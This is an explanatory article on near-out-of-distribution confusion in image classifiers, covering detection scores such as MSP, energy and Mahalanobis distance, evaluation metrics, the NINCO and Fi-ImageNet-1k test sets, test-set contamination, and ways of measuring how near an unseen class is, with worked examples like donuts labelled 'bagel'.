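# Near-OOD confusion between fine-grained classes: why a classifier confidently gives an unseen object the label of a similar trained class

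## How a classifier decides whether an image belongs to its classes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list before training, and the network learns only from labelled photographs of those classes. ImageNet-1K, a standard research dataset, has 1,000 of these trained classes. They include bagel but not donut, so donut is an unseen class. When a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K receives a photograph of a donut, it must still return one of the 1,000 labels, and it often returns "bagel" with high confidence.

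Developers who expect such images can add a detector, which decides whether an image shows any trained class and rejects it if not. In near-OOD confusion the detector fails too, because the donut looks so much like a bagel that the classifier labels it confidently and the detector accepts it. "OOD" is short for out-of-distribution, meaning from outside the population of images that the training photographs represent. How serious the mistake is depends on the use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the example of an unexpected material, possibly an allergen, on a food-sorting line.

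### From photograph to label

The network converts the donut photograph, layer by layer, into a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers called the penultimate features, which are the input to the last layer. For example, one feature could indicate a ring shape and another browned dough, although single features rarely have such a clear meaning.

The last layer compares this list with each trained class in turn. For every class c it stores a weight for each feature, w_c, and a constant, b_c. It multiplies features by weights, adds up the products and adds the constant. Written with f(x) for the features of image x, the result is the logit of class c:

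z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

A logit is a raw score and can take any value. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all the trained classes:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a toy classifier has only the classes bagel, pretzel and burrito, and gives an image of a donut logits of 9, 5 and 3. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, so the label is "bagel".

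The three probabilities sum to one for any image, because each is a share of the same total. The formula sets no share aside for other objects, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, traced the problem to this closed design. In their experiments, only a small fraction of unknown inputs got a low probability for every class. This is partly because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a very large lead in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

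Softmax also discards the absolute strength of the evidence for bagel. Subtracting 6 from each of the donut's logits gives 3, −1 and −3, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on how far bagel's logit is above the others.

Bendale and Boult objected to handling unknown objects with an added "other" class, because nobody can train on every possible unknown object. They proposed replacing softmax, which divides all the probability among the known classes, with OpenMax, which reserves some for "unknown". The amount reserved depends on how far an image's scores lie from the average scores of the predicted class. They recognized that OpenMax would struggle with a shark of a species missing from the known classes, because its scores may be too close to those of a known shark for the distance to justify rejecting it.

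### Unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar pictures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting images from outside the training population. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel. An image can fall outside that population because of covariate shift or semantic shift. In covariate shift, the look of the images changes while their classes stay the same. For example, a blurred photograph or pencil drawing of a bagel looks unlike the training photographs, but "bagel" is still the right label. In semantic shift, the classes themselves change, as when a classifier with no donut class is given an image of a donut. Under Krumpl and colleagues' condition for semantic shift, no class among the unseen images may also be on the classifier's list.

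According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used set of tests in this field, a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog but should refuse an object that belongs to none of its classes. Near-OOD confusion is a failure in the second case, called semantic shift, and it can happen even when the image is perfectly sharp, as the donut photograph may be.

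*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as out-of-distribution only if it contains no object from any trained class, even in the background. Plate is an ImageNet-1K class, so a photo of a donut on a plate does not count as out-of-distribution. The rule matters because a detector that accepts this photo as in-distribution may simply have detected the plate.

Open-set recognition is much the same task as out-of-distribution detection. The classifier must label images of its known classes correctly and reject images of unknown ones. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) conclude that the two fields address the same problem and differ mainly in their conventions. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset, train on some of its classes and test on the rest, and they discourage the use of extra training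 images. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection usually take the unseen images from other datasets. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from each field on the other's tests. Methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's.

When the unseen classes come from a second dataset, the photographs usually differ in style too, so a detector can score well partly by noticing the style. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard large-scale tests mix these changes in style and classes. Splitting a single dataset into trained and unseen classes comes closer to the donut example, where the camera, the lighting and the kitchen table may all be familiar. Even so, *SmoothOperator* (2026) says that most open-set tests use coarse differences between classes and that fine-grained differences are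 comparatively understudied.

An image of an unseen class is near-OOD if it resembles a trained class, such as a photo of a donut given to a classifier trained on bagels. It is far-OOD if it resembles no trained class, such as a page of handwritten digits given to an animal classifier.

### Three basic scores

A detector gives each image a score, which is higher when the image looks more familiar, and accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold. The three scores below are post-hoc, meaning developers can compute them from a finished classifier without retraining it.

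Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability of the predicted label:

MSP(x) = max_c p_c

The maximum softmax probability for the toy donut is 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline after finding that unfamiliar images tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, even though the probabilities are far too high if taken at face value. However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 9, 5 and 3 give the same score as logits of 3, −1 and −3.

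The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, restores the missing level. Its simplest form is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by:

Energy score(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

(Strictly, energy is the negative of this quantity. Liu and colleagues flip the sign so that higher means more familiar.) The first set of toy logits gives 9.02 and the second 3.02, although the MSP is 0.98 for both. The relation between the two scores is exact, because taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

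log MSP(x) = max_c z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Familiar images tend to have a high top logit and a high energy score. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the top logit minus the energy score, and the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles gave an MSP of 1.0 to a photograph from its own classes and an MSP of 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

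Mahalanobis distance skips the logits and works on the penultimate features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training images of each class as a cloud of points in feature space. They compute the centre of every cloud, the class mean μ_c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around the class means and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

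M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives a difference from the class mean less weight when the feature normally varies more. If a feature is 2 units from the mean and has a standard deviation of 4, it adds (2/4)², or 0.25, to the squared distance. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference adds 16. This example treats the features as independent, but the full matrix also accounts for correlations between them. A donut will get a low Mahalanobis score only if its features differ from the bagel mean in some direction where the training images hardly vary.

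The method assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate bell curve, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such a model gives class probabilities of the same form as softmax. The assumption is a convenient approximation, and the features of a real network need not fit it.

### Thresholds, error rates and averages

Developers do not know in advance which unseen objects will turn up, so they usually set the threshold using only images from the trained classes, at the level that accepts 95% of them and wrongly rejects the other 5%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at this threshold, is the share of unseen-class images that the detector wrongly accepts, so a lower value is better.

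Suppose that, of twenty test images from trained classes, ten have MSP scores of 0.99 or more, nine score between 0.60 and 0.97, and one difficult picture scores 0.40. To accept nineteen of the twenty (95%), the developer sets the threshold at 0.60, the lowest score among those nineteen. If ten images of donuts, an untrained class, each score 0.98, all ten pass, and FPR@95 for donuts is 100%.

Real thresholds can be even lower. For two ImageNet-1K networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, the threshold that accepts 95% of trained-class images was an MSP of 0.38, so a donut image can be accepted without an extreme score.

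AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It equals the chance that a random trained-class image scores higher than a random unseen-class image, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than guessing. In the example, each donut scores below ten of the twenty trained-class images and above the other ten, so the AUROC for donuts is 50%.

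FPR@95 depends on which images a paper defines as "positive." Zhang and colleagues choose the unseen images, so their FPR@95 is the share of trained-class images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unseen ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare between papers.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report it for all three scores on two ImageNet-1K classifiers, the older convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper uses the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets of OpenOOD v1.5.

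| AUROC, % | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 | 92.7 | 55.4 | 74.1 |

Near-OOD images are harder to detect in every row, by 9 to 19 percentage points. Part of that gap exists because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors. The ranking of the scores is more informative. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on the transformer, but it does little better than guessing on near-OOD images with ResNet-50. The energy score fixes a defect of MSP, but on the transformer it does worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and also found no method that was best throughout.

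Figures like these are averages over many unseen classes, so they can hide a class on which the detector is useless. For example, we could add nine other unseen classes to the ten donuts, each with ten images that look like nothing on the list. If all ninety of these images score below 0.40, each of the nine classes has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero. Averaged over the ten classes, AUROC is 95% and FPR@95 is 10%, so the detector looks good even though it still accepts every donut. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results class by class for this reason. The best detector in their tests had an average AUROC of 95.0% but accepted 98% of the images of one species of fur seal.

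## Documented cases: fur seals taken for sea lions, donuts for bagels

The classifier often labels photographs of the Galápagos fur seal "sea lion". The photographs come from NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built after finding serious faults in existing ones. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, none of which is in ImageNet-1K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues started from named classes in existing image collections. Thirty-five of the 64 are species from the Species dataset, whose pictures come from the nature-observation site iNaturalist. Seven are dishes from Food-101, a dataset of food photographs. The rest include landscapes, musical instruments and nursing-home equipment. For each candidate, they consulted dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether it might fall under one of the 1,000 trained classes.

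Then they looked at every photograph themselves. Because 1,000 classes are too many to keep in mind, their screen showed the five trained classes that a classifier ranked highest for the image. They discarded a photograph if any part of a trained-class object was visible, or if they could not tell. They also removed photographs in which the named object was missing, because iNaturalist has many pictures of animal tracks and remains.

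Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied and difficult classes when choosing the 64 in NINCO. The classes are not a random sample, since no list exists of everything a camera might photograph. The average error on NINCO is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but not for predicting how often a classifier in use will make this mistake.

### Errors class by class

The best detector tested combined a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR@95 averaged 27.5% over the 64 classes. The table lists its FPR@95 for five classes that it handled badly, along with the figures for MSP on the same transformer.

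| Unseen class | Trained class it resembles | Mahalanobis, FPR@95 | MSP, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% | 90% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% | 81% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% | 86% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% | 67% |
| Mean over all 64 classes | | 27.5% | 51.9% |

Very few classes have an acceptance rate close to the mean. With Mahalanobis distance, the detector accepted more than half of the images in 17 classes and at most 5% in more than twenty others. It accepted 82% of the glasses of milk but no gramophones or sweet peas. Nearly all the classes have 100 images or fewer, so a difference of a few percentage points between two classes means little. The 98% for fur seals, for example, is 89 images out of 91.

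Mahalanobis distance nearly halves the average error of MSP but barely changes the error on four of the five lookalikes. Most of the gain comes from other classes, such as redbreast sunfish, where the error falls from 76% to 2%, and Windsor chairs, where it falls from 97% to 16%. The error on high heels rises from 47% to 80%. Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed something similar with another score, the highest logit, which beat MSP on average mainly because it did better on the easier classes.

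Trying more scores helps only a little. Among the eleven tested on this transformer, the lowest error was 74% on donuts and 88% on cat-faced spiders. Spaghetti bolognese is an exception. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, accepted only 22% of those images. But ReAct did worse than Mahalanobis distance on average, and a developer who doesn't know in advance that bolognese images will appear has no reason to choose it.

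The same failure occurs in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a quite different design. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired it with Mahalanobis distance, it accepted every fur seal, 87% of the cat-faced spiders and 77% of the donuts.

Both networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a doughnut class, and then on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Donuts are therefore "unseen" only in that they are missing from the final list of classes. The earlier training helps on average. The same type of transformer, trained on ImageNet-1K alone, has a mean error of 60.0% with Mahalanobis distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the benefit was not substantially larger for the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K also contains.

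They concede that people also find the fur seal and the cat-faced spider hard to identify. The three dishes are easier. Most people can tell a donut from a bagel at a glance, for example.

### When a lookalike is really outside the class

Labeling a fur seal as a sea lion is a mistake only if the trained "sea lion" class excludes fur seals, and the class name alone may not make that clear.

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms and gives each set a short definition. ImageNet's builders searched the web for photographs using variations of each synonym, then had people check the results. A photograph in the dataset may therefore match one synonym and not another. For example, the orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. The scientific name covers only the Bornean species, but a search for "orangutan" also finds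 Sumatran ones.

Bitterwolf and colleagues resolve such conflicts by counting an image as out-of-distribution only if it fits none of the synonyms of any trained class. A Sumatran orangutan fits "orangutan", so they do not count it as out-of-distribution, and a detector that accepts it has not made an error.

The northern elephant seal is outside the sea lion class under this rule. One difference is that sea lions have external ears and elephant seals do not. Fur seals also have external ears and belong to the same family as sea lions, the eared seals. However, WordNet's definition excludes them from the sea lion class, because it describes sea lions as eared seals that are related to fur seals but lack their valuable coat.

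Donuts are similarly mistaken for bagels. WordNet defines a bagel as a glazed, yeast-raised, doughnut-shaped roll with a hard crust. A donut is not a bagel under this definition, but the shared shape makes the two easy to confuse, so a classifier has to tell them apart by the crust.

A class's definition determines the right answer, but a classifier can find that answer only if the image contains the evidence for it. A Sumatran orangutan and a rainbow lorikeet both belong to trained classes, orangutan and lorikeet, so the classifier is correct to accept them. A test that counts these acceptances as errors is faulty.

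The label "bagel" is visibly wrong for a donut covered in pink icing and sprinkles. A person can usually also tell bolognese, which has a red meat sauce, from carbonara, which has a pale sauce of egg and cheese. A detector that accepts such an image has failed to use visible evidence that a better detector could, in principle, use.

Other photographs don't show the difference between two classes. If a folded tortilla covers its filling, the picture may not show whether it is a quesadilla or a burrito. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from the team's relabelling of ImageNet. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper". That snake and the sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, evolved separately but look almost identical to a non-expert. The team settled on sidewinder after a reverse image search traced the picture to a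 wildlife biologist in Utah.

Both snakes are ImageNet classes, so this was an ordinary labelling error, but the same confusion can happen with a species that is not an ImageNet class. The source of the photograph settled which species it showed, but a classifier does not receive that information. When the pixels fit two species equally well, how confident the classifier should be depends on how common each species is among the images it will be given. High confidence in the trained class may even be reasonable if the other species rarely appears.

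Some of NINCO's fur seal and spider photographs may be impossible to identify from the image alone. For the species from iNaturalist, Bitterwolf and colleagues generally trusted the experts' identifications, and an expert may know a photo's location and date. NINCO does not separate the photographs in which the difference is visible from the rest. Still, this cannot explain the whole 98%, because a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identifies most of the same photographs correctly.

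### Older test sets contain the trained classes

Before building NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the commonly used OOD test sets for objects from the 1,000 trained classes. They examined 400 random images from each set, leaving out any they found unclear. In SSB-hard, a set meant to test fine distinctions, 41.6% of the images showed a trained class. The figure was 57.0% for Species and 59.5% for Places, a set of scenes. It was below 5% for only two sets, a collection of iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%).

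Some test classes overlap with a trained class by definition. Places includes "hayfield" as an unseen class although "hay" is on the ImageNet-1K list, and SSB-hard includes "rainbow lorikeet" although "lorikeet" is on the list. Other test classes are valid, but some of their images contain a trained object. For example, many images in the texture class "striped" show a zebra.

Automatic filtering does not reliably remove trained objects from a test set. SSB-hard selects its classes by their distance from the trained classes in WordNet's tree of concepts, but that distance does not reliably indicate what the photographs show. "Police dog", for example, is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, yet most of its images show German shepherds, which are a trained class. Filtering by image content does not work either, because a program that could remove every trained object from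 a difficult test set would already have solved the problem that the test set poses. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that someone has to check the images by hand.

Contamination raises the measured error. If p is the share of test images that show a trained class, then

measured FPR = (1 − p) × (share of truly unseen images accepted) + p × (share of trained-class images accepted)

In SSB-hard, a fraction p = 0.416 of the images labeled as unseen also contain a trained object. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with a trained object and rejects all others would therefore have a measured error of 0.416 × 0.95, or about 40%, even though it was right to accept those images. Real detectors can have a lower measured error because many of the trained objects are small or in the background and the classifier misses them.

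This also means that a classifier can score better by missing objects from trained classes. In one test image, a pole stands beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is a trained class, and the test counted its high confidence as a mistake. ResNet-50, a weaker network, recognised nothing with confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected. Another image shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges behind it. The transformer recognised the oranges, and the test again counted this as a mistake. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was low enough to count as a correct rejection.

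Contaminated images also distort comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from their sample of Species, the error of MSP on a vision transformer fell by about 26 percentage points and the error of Mahalanobis distance by about 33. The contaminated images had made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of its apparent mistakes on Species were images that did contain a trained class.

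In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with EVA02-L, a much stronger network, using the best of 21 detection scores for each test set. Over eleven older sets, the average FPR@95 was 22.6% on the full versions and 12.2% on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. For SSB-hard, it fell from 33.1% to 24.0%. About a quarter of the unseen images in that set were still accepted as trained classes, so contamination exaggerates near-OOD confusion but does not explain all of it.

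SSB-hard is still widely used. It and NINCO make up the near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, so some of this contamination affects the near-OOD figures that Shin and Kim reported for three basic scores. It does not affect the donut and fur seal examples, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had inspected each of those photographs.

### Lookalikes inside ImageNet

NINCO's images come from other collections, so a detector may still reject a donut because of the photograph's style. To rule this out, researchers need images of unseen classes that were taken and collected in the same way as the training images.

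ImageNet accidentally includes some images that show none of its classes. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use to test classifiers, and showed in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that many of the original labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled the same images with seven trained annotators, who worked through related classes together and could see suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no ImageNet-1K class.

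A near-OOD test needs images that contain no trained class but whose contents someone can identify. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 images that the relabelling had left without a class. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet-1K class and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

Two people independently examined each image. They had a description from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, and the results of a reverse image search. They also saw the original label, the trained classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. For example, ImageNet had labelled a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, as "electric ray", and the annotators had to compare the photograph with all of these classes before they could accept it as an unseen class.

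If the two annotators agreed, their verdict stood. Otherwise, a third joined them, and they marked the image ambiguous unless all three reached the same conclusion. An image entered the test set only if the annotators could name a specific class for it outside the list and saw no object from a trained class in the picture.

Only 655 images passed, about a quarter of the candidates, and they cover 522 classes. Another 962 showed a trained class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The earlier annotators' firmer verdict, that an image showed no ImageNet-1K class, was wrong for 197 of 474 images. These annotators had training, good tools and time, but still found it hard to decide what belonged to a class.

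In the resulting dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, the annotators marked 358 images (54.7%) as fine-grained, meaning that the object is closely related to its original ImageNet class. These include a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, labeled "weasel", and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". The other 297 images have a looser connection to their original label, so the test isn't limited to close lookalikes. One shows a sky full of clouds labeled "wool", and another shows a pattern of hexagons labeled "honeycomb".

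### How detectors do on the new images

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detection scores each. The best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, meaning it accepted almost two thirds of the images of unseen classes. It used DINOv3-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter network that had learned its features from unlabelled photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept those features fixed and trained only a new last layer on ImageNet-1K. They later tested 22 more classifiers, and none did better.

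The comparison with NINCO is clearest when the classifier and the score stay the same. With a variant of Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to the same length, EVA02-L gives these results:

| Test set | Images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The small size of the new set (655 images) cannot explain the gap of 48 percentage points, because the 95% margin of error is below 3.9 points.

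The best result on NINCO has improved from 27.5% in 2023 to 16.9%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged over classes and Rozumnyi and colleagues over images. In the newer tests, with the best score for each network, replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L cuts the error on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k only from 80.2% to 65.0%.

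Switching to a better detection score also helps less on Fi-ImageNet-1k. For the type of transformer that did best in the original NINCO tests, replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance lowers the error from 78.3% to 69.2%, whereas on NINCO it lowered the average error from 51.9% to 27.5%. The five lookalikes in the NINCO results show the same pattern, with large gains on average but small ones where the resemblance is strong.

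These results apply to classifiers with a fixed list of classes and detectors that have no information about the classes missing from that list. Vision-language models given the correct names of the missing classes reject most of the same images.

### Images that had already fooled people

Some of the difficulty comes from how these images got into the test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports that about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet. Probably few of them were specialists in weasels. A photograph of a tayra entered the weasel class only if it came up in a search for weasels and the workers then agreed that it showed a weasel. Most photographs in which the tayra was obviously not a weasel would have failed that check.

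As a hypothetical example, suppose that a search for weasels returns 100 photographs of tayras, and workers reject 90 of them but mistake the other 10 for weasels. Suppose also that a detector accepts 10 of the 90 rejected photographs and 7 of the other 10. Its error rate on tayras in general is then 17%, but on a test set built only from the workers' mistakes, it is 70%.

The 65% applies to images that human labellers had already mistaken for a trained class, so it should not be read as the error rate for an ordinary photograph of a similar unseen class. NINCO is also selective, since Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for difficult classes, but they did not require that a person had mislabelled each photograph. It is unclear how much of the gap between the two test sets comes from using images that people had mislabelled, and how much from the matching style of the photographs. Rozumnyi and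 colleagues say that the shared origin reduces differences in style but does not remove all of them.

The later checks partly have the opposite effect. Rozumnyi and colleagues left out the 980 ambiguous images, which probably removed many in which the decisive feature was not visible. Some may remain, because a reverse image search can identify an animal from the caption on the original web page, as it did with the snake from Utah. The label of such an image is reliable, but the picture alone may still not be enough to reject the trained class.

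ImageNet's training photographs went through much the same process of web search and checking by non-experts, so some of them presumably carry the same mistakes. If a few tayras are labeled "weasel" in the training set, the network has learned to class tayras as weasels, even though the dictionary definition excludes them. A detector that compares new images with those training examples is then less likely to reject a tayra.

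## What it means for an unseen class to be near

A tayra is near the trained class "weasel" because the two animals are related, while a donut is near "bagel" because the two look alike. Researchers have measured nearness by how closely the classes are related, how similar their images look, and how often a classifier confuses them. These measures can rate the same pair differently, so a near-OOD result depends partly on which one the researchers chose.

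### Distance in a tree of classes

WordNet, the database behind ImageNet's classes, arranges its concepts roughly as a tree, with broad concepts near the root and specific ones at the tips. The simplest measure of nearness is the number of steps between two classes in this tree. Sea lion and fur seal are two steps apart, one up from "sea lion" to "eared seal" and one down to "fur seal".

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used this distance to build the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In its largest part, the trained classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the unseen ones come from a cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. For each candidate, they added up the distances to all 1,000 trained classes. They then sorted the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 classes for an Easy set and 1,000 for a Hard set. The Hard set is SSB-hard, in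 which Bitterwolf and colleagues later found so many objects from trained classes. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to study new classes separately from new styles, for which they used corrupted and artistic versions of ImageNet pictures.

The total measures how close a class is to the whole list, so it can hide a single close relative. Suppose a list has ten trained classes. One unseen class is 2 steps from one of them and 14 steps from each of the other nine, for a total of 128. Another is 10 steps from all ten, for a total of 100. The second class counts as nearer, although only the first has a sibling on the list.

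For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues used visible attributes instead of a tree. Each photograph in the bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compared species by how often each attribute occurs in them. They trained on 100 species and sorted another 100 into Easy, Medium and Hard, according to how closely their attributes matched those of a trained species. This partly measures appearance, but it covers only the attributes that somebody chose to label.

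Detection got worse on the nearer classes in each case. With the highest logit as the score, AUROC on birds was 88.3% for the Easy species and 79.3% for the Medium and Hard species together. On aircraft it fell from 90.7% to 82.3%, and on ImageNet from 78.7% to 72.8%. The number of unseen classes made much less difference. AUROC dropped by about 0.6 points when Vaze and colleagues went from 1,000 randomly chosen unseen classes to 10,000.

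### When relation and appearance disagree

WordNet places the bagel closer to the croissant than to the donut, although the donut is the one a person might mistake for a bagel in a blurry photograph. The bagel and the croissant are two steps apart because both are kinds of roll, even though one is a ring and the other a flaky crescent. The donut is six steps from the bagel because the two share only the category of baked goods, which the donut reaches through fried cake and cake, and the bagel through roll and bread.

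Classifiers can also make such mistakes between classes that are much further apart. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. It labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes "bank vault", and they attributed this to the objects' round shape. They had used WordNet distances to decide which ImageNet classes were near, and noticed that these distances also fail to capture the link between an object and its setting. For example, "bedroom" may be a good label for a photograph of a bed, even though a bed is not a kind of bedroom.

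Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) objected in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers were calling datasets near or far without a model-independent measure. They define near images as those that look like the training images but belong to none of the trained classes. Far images differ from the training images in both appearance and class. Images that look different but belong to a trained class are "shifted", meaning covariate shift. By this definition, a donut is nearer to "bagel" than a croissant is.

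To measure appearance, Mukhoti and colleagues use a score called LPIPS, which agrees well with human judgements of how alike two pictures look. It passes both pictures through a network that has already learned to recognise images. At every layer it subtracts one picture's activations (the numbers the layer produces) from the other's, position by position. It then squares the differences, averages them over the positions and adds up the layers:

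d(x₁, x₂) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) ‖f^l(x₁) − f^l(x₂)‖²

Here f^l(x) stands for the activations of layer l, and H_l W_l is the number of positions in that layer. A small d means the pictures look alike. However, the score compares two pictures, not two classes. Because it compares them position by position, two photographs of the same bagel from different angles can have a large d.

Mukhoti and colleagues used the score to train an image generator that produces near-OOD images for a given training set. Detectors that did very well on the usual test sets did consistently worse on these images.

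### Confusion after training on both classes

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure nearness by the mistakes of classifiers that have had both sets of classes in training. They combine the trained and unseen classes into one labelled dataset and train several classifiers on it, five in their own work. For a new image x, they average the probability that the N classifiers give to each class k:

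c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x)

They then take a set D of held-out images from the unseen class. For each image they add up the probability that went to the original trained classes, C_in. The logarithm of the average is the confusion log probability, or CLP:

CLP(D) = log [ (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈C_in} c_k(x) ]

For example, suppose five classifiers have learned bagel, pretzel, burrito and donut, and we want to measure how near donut is to the other three classes. On three held-out donut photographs, the classifiers give those three classes a combined probability of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the CLP is log 0.3, or −1.20. The CLP would be 0, its highest value, if the classifiers gave the other classes all the probability, and a large negative number if they gave them almost none.

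The measure uses visual similarity as a network detects it, not a hierarchy of classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, leopard is a near class because the ten include dog and cat. They include nothing similar to orange or oak tree. The measure is also asymmetric. It counts donuts that the classifiers mistake for bagels but not the reverse, which suits the purpose because only the first mistake gives an unseen object the label of a trained class.

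A developer can compute the CLP only for a class with labelled photographs, so it is useful for grading tests but not for detecting unexpected objects. It may also make a class look easier than it is, because a network trained on two classes can separate them easily even when a network trained on only one confuses them. For example, the detectors failed on the fur seals in NINCO, but the seals' CLP would probably not be especially high, since a classifier trained with a fur seal class recognises most of them.

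### How detection changes with distance

Biological classification gives a cleaner tree than WordNet because every species has fixed levels above it, such as genus, family and order. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used it to vary the distance between trained and unseen classes step by step. They trained one set of classifiers on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested them on other species from the same collection of nature photographs. The networks started from scratch, so unlike many networks pretrained on ImageNet, they had not already been trained on any of the unseen species.

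Lang and colleagues measure distance in hops, the number of taxonomic levels from an unseen species up to the first group it shares with a trained one. A bird in the same genus as a trained bird is one hop away, and one in the same family but a different genus is two. Beyond four hops the species is no longer a bird, and at seven it is a plant or fungus. This distance depends only on the closest trained species, unlike the total in the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

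For the first four distances, they published AUROC figures for classifiers whose training labels were one level finer than the shared group:

| Distance | Shared group | Training labels | AUROC on birds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | genus | species | 68.0 |
| 2 hops | family | genus | 76.0 |
| 3 hops | order | family | 77.4 |
| 4 hops | birds | order | 73.2 |

The training labels change from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of distance, and the dip at four hops may come from the coarse labels. But the classifier trained on species did better than each of the other three at that classifier's own distance, so its AUROC rose from 68.0% at one hop to more than 76% at two. On insects one hop away, a species classifier had an AUROC of 75.3%.

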